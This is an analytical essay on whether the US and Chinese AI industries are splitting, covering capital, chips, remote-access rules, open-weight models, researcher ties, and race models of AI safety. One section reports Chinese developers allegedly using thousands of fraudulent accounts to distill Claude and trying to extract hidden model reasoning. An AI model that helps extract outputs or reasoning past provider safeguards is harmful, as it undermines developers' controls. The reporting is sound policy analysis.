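Government-linked investors joined fewer than ten Chinese AI deals a year before 2018. In 2025 they joined more than 140, about one in seven. KrASIA's *Beijing takes the reins of dollar-starved unicorns* describes the same trend across all industries. Chen, Gong and Li (2022) found in *Coming to the Rescue* that independent Chinese funds invested less in the industries most exposed to the trade war with the United States, while government funds kept investing and supplied more follow-on money.

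Large Chinese companies matter even more. Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that China's leading internet companies would invest more than $70 billion in AI in 2026. That is more than six times what all Chinese AI start-ups raised from venture investors in 2025.

Young, unproven companies have been harder to fund. Chinese venture firms often run separate dollar and yuan funds. They raise the dollars mainly abroad and the yuan at home, from local governments, companies and individuals who tend to want their money back sooner. Experts cited in *Biden's decree zaps lucrative investments in China's chip and AI sectors* (Jiang, Pan and Deng) doubted that yuan funds could be as patient and as willing to take risks as dollar funds. Early-stage funding for Chinese AI fell from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in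 2025, a much steeper drop than for later stages. The loss of foreign money can't explain the whole drop, because foreigners supplied only a small part of early-stage funding.

Gulf investors filled some of the gap. In 2024 Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, joined a round of about $400 million for Zhipu, a leading Chinese model developer. Part 851 would not apply to such a fund unless Americans helped direct the deal. The Manus order also matters little to an investor that wants a small stake, since Beijing objected to a foreign company taking over the whole project. Pressure on Gulf funds comes mainly from the CFIUS fast track, which favors investors with few Chinese ties.

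Neither measure hurts state investors. If Part 851 removes American bidders and the Manus order discourages European ones, founders will have fewer alternatives when a local government offers money. Having a government shareholder may also make it harder for a company to move abroad later.

### Founders who moved, and investors who sold

Chinese founders kept access to American money mainly by relocating. Manus moved to Singapore. HeyGen, which makes AI-generated video, began in Shenzhen and moved to Los Angeles, where it reportedly asked its Chinese shareholders to sell to American ones.

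The Manus order made Singapore much less useful to founders. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that founders are canceling plans to move abroad, sell their companies or raise American and European money. The article names no companies and gives no numbers, so it is better evidence of founders' mood than of how many have changed their plans.

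China's new outbound investment regulations add a more lasting obstacle. The Times of India reports that they cover the movement of staff as well as capital, including when a company sends technical experts abroad or runs training there. Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics told the paper that the rules mainly target Chinese companies and investors, to keep sensitive technology under Beijing's oversight. FDD (2026), an American think tank that favors a hard line on China, stresses that the rules tie outbound investment to export controls. Officials therefore have clearer grounds to stop a founder from moving a business out of China piece by piece.

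Part 851 would close the Singapore route from the American side. Because of its Chinese ties, a Singapore company run by Chinese founders could then be off limits to American funds, and Beijing could also block its sale to an American company. Moving to the United States might still work, because Part 850 does not treat a Chinese citizen who is a permanent resident of the United States as a Chinese person. If the final version of Part 851 keeps that exception, a founder with a green card in California would be in a better position than one with a work visa in Singapore, but would still need to get the technology out of China.

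Some companies stay where they are and change their shareholders instead. Manus did so under orders, when its early Chinese investors arranged to buy it back from Meta. Part 851 would change ownership more slowly. It would bar American funds from most new funding rounds, so their existing stakes would shrink as companies issued new shares. A 10 percent stake would fall to 8 percent if the company increased its share count by a quarter. A fund selling its stake privately would find few American buyers, and the Manus order makes a sale to a foreign technology company less likely, so Chinese investors could bargain for a lower price.

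### Venture firms that split

Dollar funds were important in building China's internet industry. Gao (2023), in *Examining US Investments in China*, writes that they backed many of its most valuable start-ups and that both sides profited. Often a Chinese team chose the companies while an American firm provided its brand and its investors.

That arrangement broke up in 2023. In June, Sequoia Capital, one of Silicon Valley's best-known firms, announced that it would split into three independent firms, one for the United States and Europe, one for China, and one for India and Southeast Asia. The Chinese firm became HSG, later a shareholder in Manus. In September, GGV Capital announced a similar split between its American and Asian businesses. Before Sequoia's announcement, Osawa's *U.S. Investors Are Bailing Out of China Funds* had reported that some investors were already leaving China funds.

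These splits came before the Treasury had written its rules. When HSG invests in a Beijing start-up, an analyst may now record a Chinese investor instead of an American one, even if the same partners made the decision, so part of the fall in the American share may be a change of label. But the separation did end the sharing of profits and internal support between the Chinese and American firms.

Part 851 would give firms that still combine American and Chinese partners a strong reason to separate. Its flat ban would keep an American partner out of nearly all Chinese AI deals, and a firm might decide that a partner who can't work on AI is of little use in China. The Manus order is another reason to separate, because a purely Chinese firm can offer founders money that raises fewer doubts in Beijing.

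### Hong Kong as the way out

Venture investors in Chinese startups used to be able to sell their shares through a foreign takeover or a New York listing. Hong Kong listings have become the main alternative. In January 2026 the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax and the chip designers Biren Technology and Iluvatar CoreX listed there within eight days, raising a combined $2.4 billion. Tng and George attribute these listings to faster approvals in Hong Kong, rising share prices and political pressure on Chinese companies to avoid the United States. New York remains open in principle, but the self-driving company WeRide raised only $120 million there in 2024, at a valuation of $4.3 billion.

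The Manus order makes a Hong Kong listing more valuable, since investors can no longer count on selling to a company like Meta. A listing also avoids much of the American rule, Part 851, which is aimed at private investment. An American fund that the rule would have barred from MiniMax's private rounds can buy its shares on the exchange. Chinese and Gulf investors are also more willing to fund the earlier rounds when they expect American buyers after a listing, and the rule cannot easily prevent this effect.

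## What a split AI ecosystem is, and how far the split has gone

American investors can still buy shares in Chinese AI companies on the Hong Kong exchange, so screening hasn't fully ended even the investment ties it was designed to control. The American and Chinese AI industries also share chips, models, know-how and researchers, and these ties have weakened at very different rates.

### What counts as a split

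A split requires largely separate capital, chips, models, researchers and rules, but people often use the word for competition, self-sufficiency or differences in regulation. OpenAI and Google compete, but they hire from the same pool of researchers and depend on the same Taiwanese chip factories. A self-sufficient country could manage without trade but may still trade heavily, as the United States does in food. Where only the regulations differ, a German bank and an American one can run the same model, though the German bank has more legal duties.

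If AI development is splitting into national ecosystems, foreign chips, models and co-authors should make up a falling share of the total, and companies should stay with domestic suppliers even after foreign ones become available again. Continued purchases, downloads and joint papers are evidence against a split. So are delays that one side suffers when the other withdraws something it had provided, because they show that the two sides were still connected when the restriction took effect.

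Lin, Hua and Ying (2026), in *The AI Triad*, describe three diverging ecosystems, led by the United States, China and the European Union. They argue that differences in model architecture, data rules, staff mobility and software platforms are making convergence harder. Europe fits the definition above poorly, because its most distinctive feature in their account is a regulation, the EU's AI Act. Their point about architecture is also doubtful. American and Chinese developers both build on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and programmers in each country routinely modify the other's open-weight models.

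### Chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it relaxed its licensing policy in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which allowed case-by-case review of license applications for some chips, including Nvidia's H200. BIS had previously expected to refuse those applications.

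Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the American export controls, according to Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026. President Trump's agreement to the H200 sales came too late to restore that position. Beijing was already steering companies toward domestic chips by then, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). It also requires Chinese companies to get approval before importing even the Nvidia chips that American rules allow, according to 劉's *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (2026), published on the Taiwanese site Newtalk.

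TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), citing the latest market count from the research firm IDC, reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run models, in China in the first half of 2026. That was 44 percent fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Four smaller Chinese makers together had another 19 percent of the market.

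These figures count chips without regard to their computing power. IDC did not specify which products make up Nvidia's share, or whether they include the advanced B200 and B300, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%*, 2026). By the measure that American export rules use, a B200 equals about 2.3 of Nvidia's older H100s, while an H20, the chip Nvidia designed for China, equals about a seventh of an H100. Nvidia's 678,000 chips could therefore equal anywhere from roughly 100,000 to 1.5 million H100s, depending on the mix.

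Market share is also a poor guide to who supplies chips for the most demanding work. A July article in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES reported that Chinese chips had more than half the market but Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). "Chinese" chips may also contain foreign parts. In 2025 the research firm TechInsights took apart samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C and found processor components from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix.

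Chinese developers could also rent time on Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report in The Information that overseas Nvidia chips were crucial to Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The New York Times reported that the company Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, Malaysia.

A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, so the Treasury, which runs investment screening, now shapes chip controls as well. President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the dispute over AI chips unresolved.

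Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule that requires suppliers of advanced American chips to get a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule applies worldwide. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters is in China, and the rule treats companies from other arms-embargoed countries the same way. Data centers that work as one network count together. Operators that already serve such customers above the "significant" threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license.

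Cornelißen puts the limit at about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. At full speed, 750 H100s perform about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. They would need 46 days to complete the roughly 3 × 10^24 operations that outside analysts estimate for DeepSeek-V3, and more than four years to reach 10^26. In practice, training would take longer. Under the limit, a Chinese developer can rent enough computing power abroad to refine a model or train a modest one, but not one at the largest scale. It could rent from several unconnected sites, but spreading a single training run across them would be difficult.

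The headquarters test in the remote-access rule defines a Chinese AI company more narrowly than Part 851, the Treasury's proposed investment rule. Suppose a start-up has Chinese founders, but it and its ultimate parent are headquartered in Singapore. The investment rule could bar an American fund from buying shares in it, but the remote-access rule would not count it as Chinese when it rented chips from an American data center.

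### Closed models and distillation

American developers of closed models have shut out Chinese customers largely on their own initiative. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic went further and refused service to companies more than 50 percent owned by companies based in China or other unsupported regions, wherever the customers operate. Like investment screening, this rule is based on ownership, but it is part of a company's terms of service, not a law.

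Customers that a developer refuses can still try to gain access through intermediaries or false accounts, and can use the answers they collect for distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, 3.4 million of which it attributed to Moonshot. By September, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, and OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Anthropic's two figures for Moonshot may cover different periods, and both accusers compete with the companies they accuse.

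The US government took up the complaint in April 2026. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused groups based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and said the government would share information with the companies. The companies still do most of the practical work, banning suspicious accounts and making their models' outputs less useful for training.

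Reuters reported on 26 November 2026 that these safeguards had slowed Chinese AI development (published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). According to the report, Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but missed the date, and a person familiar with the matter partly blamed the safeguards. GLM-5.5 is designed to have about 3 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match much larger models.

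Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. Reuters' sources said the gap could grow to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas computing power, which would delay Kimi K4 until around mid-2027. The new American rule could also push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Only one of the two American measures had been in place long enough to explain a missed date in November. The chip rule was a week old, so its effects on both companies are forecasts. The forecast for Moonshot also assumes a complete loss of overseas computing, but the rule does not restrict smaller rentals. All the information comes from anonymous sources, and people at a company that is behind schedule may prefer to blame Washington rather than their own engineering.

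Despite those doubts, the report is good evidence that the two industries were still connected in late 2026. A Chinese developer would not have slowed after losing access to American models or chips if it no longer needed them.

The two companies have responded differently. Constantin reports that Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta, is trying to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The same licensing threshold will apply to the computing power it seeks in Europe. Z.ai has partly opened its own data center, which runs on Chinese chips. If the American restrictions stay in place, more companies will probably have to do the same.

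### An American product on a Chinese model

Open-weight models work against the split, because some American companies build on Chinese ones. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer-service agent. In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of coding software, acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but said that most of the computation behind the finished model came from its own training.

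The most detailed usage figures come from a December 2025 study by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 and almost 30 percent in some weeks of 2025, averaging about 13 percent over the year studied. OpenRouter's customers come from many countries and are unusually willing to switch models, so the figures probably overstate the use of Chinese models by large American companies.

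It is unclear whether a product like Composer 2 belongs to one ecosystem or two. Someone who believes the split is real can point out that the American company downloads the Chinese developer's weights once, then relies on its own staff and American computing power. The developer cannot switch the product off, and Composer 2 would keep working even if China banned open releases.

But the company will eventually want a better base model, and will then depend on new Chinese releases. If the chip rule delays Kimi K4 until mid-2027, an American product team that planned to build on it must wait or choose another model, such as an open-weight model from OpenAI, Google or Nvidia. An American restriction on a Chinese supplier can therefore affect an American company, which would not happen if the two ecosystems were separate.

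Distillation also makes Chinese and American AI development harder to separate. If Moonshot learned from Claude, some of Claude's capabilities may have passed to Kimi in Beijing and then come back to San Francisco in products that use it. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much, if any, did, but it would be strange to call such a product purely Chinese or purely American. Open-weight models still form one ecosystem, although users can easily leave any particular supplier.

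### China's proposal to control know-how

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The Commerce Ministry, 商务部 (2026), issued the proposal jointly with the science ministry. It would add the technologies to China's catalog of those that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a license. The public could comment until 15 November.

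Until the revised catalog takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register before they transfer ownership abroad or license the technology for foreign use. They must also register before a foreign owner or controller replaces the technology's Chinese one. That rule would cover a sale like that of Manus to Meta if the acquired company's technology was on the list and still in China. Officials would then learn of the deal before it closed, instead of starting an assessment afterward.

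*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), an article for the state news agency Xinhua, describes proposed changes to China's list of technologies banned or restricted from export. The changes would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and would require a license to export technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities. The Ministry of Commerce's spokesperson said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that the proposal targeted no particular country.

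The controls depend on how a foreigner uses a model:

- Access through an app, a website or a programming interface would fall outside them, even if the model itself is on the restricted list.
- Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would require a license. The license would be automatic in lower-risk cases, such as a Chinese company's own overseas cloud.
- Open-source releases, joint research with foreign resources and work on international standards would also qualify for automatic licenses.
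- Technology that its developers have already published would be exempt.

A provider can stop serving a user of its online service at any time, but a customer that installs the model has the technology itself. This difference explains the first two rules but not the third, since an open release gives the technology to everyone. Beijing evidently thinks having foreign developers build on Chinese models is worth the loss of control.

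Even with automatic licenses, officials would learn of each release and could later make approval harder. So far, they have moved quickly. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an announcement by Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to the state broadcaster, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. Approving two prominent companies within six days helps promote the policy, but their cases may not be typical.

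The United States has meanwhile dropped its own attempt to control models. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a license requirement for the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 chip rule formally removed the requirement. American export law still covers much technical information about chips. If China adopts its proposal, it will have the kind of licensing system for AI models that the United States abandoned.

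### Researchers, travel and conferences

Joint research has grown more slowly but has not collapsed, as far as the available counts show. Stanford University's AI Index found that the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew only 2.1 percent in the final year, the slowest growth of the period.

WIRED counted papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. In 2025, 141 of 5,290 papers had authors from institutions in both the United States and China, compared with 134 of 4,497 the year before. The share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. WIRED also found that 106 papers with Chinese-affiliated authors used Meta's Llama models, and 63 with American-affiliated authors used Alibaba's Qwen models.

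Co-authorship counts measure academic contact better than they measure the movement of commercial know-how. A Chinese engineer at an American company counts as an American author, and the leading companies no longer publish much of their most valuable work.

Travel has become more difficult in both directions. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. In May 2025, the US State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. In August, President Trump said 600,000 Chinese students could come, which made it hard to predict what the policy would be in practice.

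NeurIPS held part of its 2025 conference in Mexico City, partly because of visa problems. In March 2026 its organizers announced a policy that would have excluded submissions from many institutions under American sanctions and restrictions. The China Association for Science and Technology responded that it would stop funding scholars to attend. The organizers, evidently unwilling to lose China's researchers, apologized and narrowed the policy to what they considered legally necessary.

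### Singapore, the Gulf and Europe

Most third countries use both American and Chinese AI products, whereas a full split would limit them to one or the other. In September 2025, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on the Chinese model Qwen and run on chips from the American company Cerebras. AI Singapore, a national research program, also used Qwen for a version of its model for Southeast Asian languages.

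Gulf governments have had to make clearer choices about hardware and investment. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 after the Emirati company agreed to remove Chinese equipment. Saudi and Emirati companies later received American permission to buy large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips.

Singapore's position is less secure. The November rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS fears that chips sold there will end up in China. It exempts buyers with American headquarters or parents, as long as the exporter reports the sales. A Microsoft data center in Johor can therefore obtain chips more easily than a Malaysian competitor, so the rule helps American cloud companies as well as restricting Chinese ones.

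Europe is closer to the United States than to China in hardware. Most European developers train on American chips, and the Netherlands has restricted exports of some of ASML's chipmaking machines since 2023, after pressure from Washington. European privacy law applies to both American and Chinese products. Italy temporarily stopped ChatGPT in 2023 and blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025. Such decisions reflect differences in regulation and do not align Europe with either country.

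The United States puts pressure on foreign data centers mainly through their suppliers. It attaches conditions to chips that apply wherever the chips are, so it can make these data centers sort their customers by nationality without persuading the local government to pass a law. The Business Times reports that Asian data centers are already looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that Malaysia is preparing to alert its data centers to companies on American blacklists. The hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 to $7.19, between the end of October and 24 November. This is consistent with a loss of Chinese demand, but a month of prices isn't enough to rule out other causes, such as new supply.

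The pressure also carries a risk for Washington, because governments that find American chips difficult to buy may turn to Huawei. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei chips, and the government withdrew the statement a day later, shortly after Washington had warned against using them. If Chinese manufacturers can eventually supply enough chips for export, such warnings will be harder to enforce. For now, third countries depend mainly on the American side for chips but can choose models from either side.

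### Which ties are cut, and by what

| Layer | State in December 2026 | Strongest influence |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Mostly separate, with Hong Kong listings as the main opening | Politics and poor returns at first; screening helps to keep money out |
| Chips | Separating quickly, but Chinese developers still rely on Nvidia for advanced training | US export controls, reinforced by Beijing's preference for domestic chips |
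| Closed models | Mostly separate, with leaks through distillation | American companies' own terms and safeguards |
| Open-weight models | Joined | Chinese companies' decision to release their weights |
| Know-how | Published work is shared; company transfers face more controls | China's technology export list and the Manus order |
| Researchers | Joined, with fewer easy opportunities to meet | Visa policy and Chinese travel advice |

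Chip controls have done more than investment screening to separate the two industries. They affect every Chinese company that trains large models, including those that never wanted a foreign investor. They also gave Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have kept buying Nvidia's products. Screening affects fewer companies and limits what they can build only indirectly. Apart from its effect on funding, it probably widened the split most through the Manus order, which discouraged Chinese founders from taking technology abroad.

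China might have replaced Nvidia even without the controls. Beijing wanted its own processors long before 2022, and by 2016 China could build some of them, including those in the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. But if Huang's figure is right, Nvidia still held about 95 percent of the market when the controls took effect, so the government had not yet persuaded many buyers to use domestic chips. The controls made those chips a commercial necessity, and once companies had begun to switch, Beijing could insist that they continue.

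Washington probably can no longer reverse the split in chips by itself. After it allowed sales of the H200, Chinese orders did not recover as Nvidia had hoped. Moonshot's efforts to rent American chips in third countries suggest that many Chinese developers would buy more American chips if both governments allowed it. A complete separation in chips would make it harder for either side to monitor the other's training runs.

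## Does a split make cooperation on AI safety harder or easier? The general arguments

Cooperation on AI safety can mean agreeing on common standards, warning each other about accidents, or checking that the other side keeps its promises. Some people think a split destroys the contacts that all three depend on. Others think those contacts cause many of the quarrels, and that rivals who deal with each other less can agree more easily on the few dangers they share.

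### Why a split might make cooperation harder

Commercial ties can give a government information it would otherwise need spies to collect. Nvidia knows roughly how many chips it has sold in China, and a data center operator in Malaysia knows how much computing power it rents to a Chinese customer. If Chinese developers train on Huawei chips at home, no foreign supplier has such records. Commercial ties reveal less about training methods, because leading companies hide their best techniques even from domestic competitors. American officials can still download a Chinese open-weight model to study how it behaves. Losing these ties would therefore make it much harder to count chips, but would have less effect on judging models.

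Ties may also build trust, because people who have worked together share a vocabulary and know whom to call. But *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can use it against others. The state can watch what passes through (the panopticon effect) or cut a rival off (the chokepoint effect). The United States and its European allies could do both with SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment messages. On the internet, the United States collected data through American companies but had no institutions that could make those companies shut other countries out.

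Countries that fear being cut off from a supply network have a reason to leave it. Farrell and Newman report that Washington's 2018 decision to cut the Chinese manufacturer ZTE off from its suppliers apparently led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy* argues that the United States now faces the kind of coercion it has used on others, and China's 2025 limits on rare earths fit that description. Ties that either side can use as weapons do little to build trust, but they can help enforce an agreement, because a country that supplies chips can punish cheating by withholding them. It loses that option once the other country stops buying its chips.

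A split may also increase hostility. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races to build advanced AI makes its rivals more likely to race, and Beijing may see American limits on chips and capital as part of a race. But hostility also helped cause the split, and cutting ties can remove occasions for conflict. Without cross-border ownership there would have been no dispute over TikTok or Manus. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little, yet *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) points out that they found common interests in preventing accidental nuclear war and limiting chemical and biological weapons. So rivals can cooperate without much trade, although several of the main Cold War agreements came only after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments.

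Finally, a split gives each side more reasons to hide its work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will promote secrecy, which would make public debate about the dangers harder. Funding also affects disclosure, since a Chinese developer that lists its shares in Hong Kong has to publish a prospectus that Americans can read, while one funded by local government does not. However, rivals sometimes want to show what they can do. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 as displays that could deter a rival. Chinese companies that publish model weights to attract foreign users also reveal a good deal.

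### Why a split might make cooperation easier

Safety talks can expose trade secrets. An engineer who explains how her company stops a model from giving advice on weapons may also reveal how the company trained it. Such disclosures do less harm if American and Chinese companies no longer sell to the same customers, but the companies still compete in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, and governments worry more about military value than about sales. Werbach observes that some dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack, are useful to armies and intelligence agencies, and he doubts that either country will give them up. A split could even make officials more cautious, because when few products, investors or researchers cross the border, safety talks account for more of what the other side can learn and look more like a possible leak.

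Another argument for a split is that two governments that control their own companies have only each other to bargain with, and need not worry about American shareholders in Chinese companies or Chinese owners of American ones. But keeping foreign owners out does not give a government control over what its companies build. CFIUS can stop a Chinese fund from buying into an American developer but has no say over the models the developer trains.

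Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government has an institution with both the expertise to evaluate advanced models and the authority to act on the results. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience testing these models, but companies take part voluntarily and the center can't block a release. In China, at least eight ministries, agencies and military bodies have a stake in the subject. The two governments first held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel lapsed after the US administration changed. Asia Society mainly blames the lapse on its staffing by general diplomats and security officials who lacked technical capacity and authority over the models, a problem that a split does nothing to fix.

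Separately built models might also share fewer flaws. If two countries train on different data with different methods, a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may fail on the other, and a single hidden defect is less likely to disable systems in both countries at once. Distillation and open weights weaken this argument because they already mix the two countries' models. Werbach finds both governments moving toward support for open weights, so the mixing will probably continue. Even if the models became less alike, that would not clearly help cooperation, because countries can make more use of each other's warnings and repairs when their models share flaws.

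### A model of the race

How much care developers take depends on how hostile they are to each other and how far apart they are in capability. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes both in a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

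A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for the team's hostility toward its rivals. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*, which is less than *e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting the other team overtake it.

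1. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the laggard can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*.
2. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − *d* to the laggard, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster.
3. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the laggard, which is the leader's chance of success times the value of a rival's success.
4. The laggard gains by overtaking if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

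The leader therefore chooses *d*/*e*, the highest safety level at which the laggard has nothing to gain, and the risk of disaster is 1 − *d*/*e*. With *d* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.25 and the risk is 75 percent. The laggard would have to cut its own safety to 0.05 to draw level. That 5 percent chance of success is worth no more to it than losing, because the leader then has a 25 percent chance of success, an outcome the laggard values at 0.2, and 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. If the lead is at least as large as the hostility, the leader can choose total safety.

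An agreement on total safety would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.25 to 1 and the laggard's from 0.05 to 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues mention such agreements without modeling them, but their assumptions show why one would be hard to keep. If the leader kept to total safety, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 1 − *d*, or 0.8, and get about four times what it would get by complying. Its gain from cheating is (1 − *d*) − (1 − *e*), or *e* − *d*. The leader would then get 0.16, less than it gets with no agreement, so it would refuse to sign unless it expected to detect cheating in time.

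| Lead (*d*) | Hostility (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster | Laggard's gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.4 |

A split can thus raise or lower the risk. If it doubles hostility from 0.4 to 0.8 while the lead stays at 0.2, the risk rises from 50 to 75 percent. If it also doubles the lead, the risk falls back to 50 percent. American chip controls and safeguards against distillation probably widen the lead for now, while Chinese spending on domestic chips may narrow it later. Even when the risk returns to 50 percent, the prospects for an agreement are not the same as before, because doubling both lead and hostility also doubles the laggard's gain from cheating.

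A wide lead may also protect less than the formula implies. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, while a very hostile one may gamble on it while still behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. Governments may not behave like people playing a game, but both results count against relying on a large lead to keep a hostile race safe.

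### Whether it helps to know the rival's strength

If ties carry information, cutting them should leave each side knowing less about the other. Armstrong and colleagues concluded, surprisingly, that knowing less could reduce the danger. They compared three kinds of race: one in which no team knows any capability, including its own, one in which each team knows only its own, and one in which everyone knows everything. For two teams with hostility of 0.8 and capabilities drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give an average risk of zero with no knowledge, 27 percent with private knowledge and 35 percent with public knowledge.

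A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak. The stronger team wins, so the winner has cut corners only if both teams are weak. When all teams' capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close, which can happen even when both teams are strong. Public knowledge is therefore generally riskier, but private knowledge can be riskier when hostility is low and capability matters little compared with cutting corners. More teams also raise the risk under public knowledge. If hostility is 0.8 and capabilities range from 0 to 0.8, the average risk is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. A split would reduce this risk if it merged many laboratories into two national projects, but both countries still have several competing developers.

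Emery-Xu and colleagues traced the information result to an assumption that the highest score always wins. Their model adds luck, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how reliably the better score wins. In their main simulation, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. At that value, a team whose score is 0.2 ahead after precautions wins about 77 percent of the time. They associate low decisiveness with early, uncertain research and high decisiveness with the final stage of a race. In 2023 they could still cite experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress since then makes a late, decisive stage more plausible, so public knowledge may be more dangerous now.

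Historical cases point in both directions on whether better information about a rival slows a race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have slowed that race. But the launch of the Sputnik satellite, also in 1957, gave public proof of a Soviet lead, which pushed Washington to speed up. These cases show how beliefs about a rival affect effort, but they show less about how much safety either side gave up.

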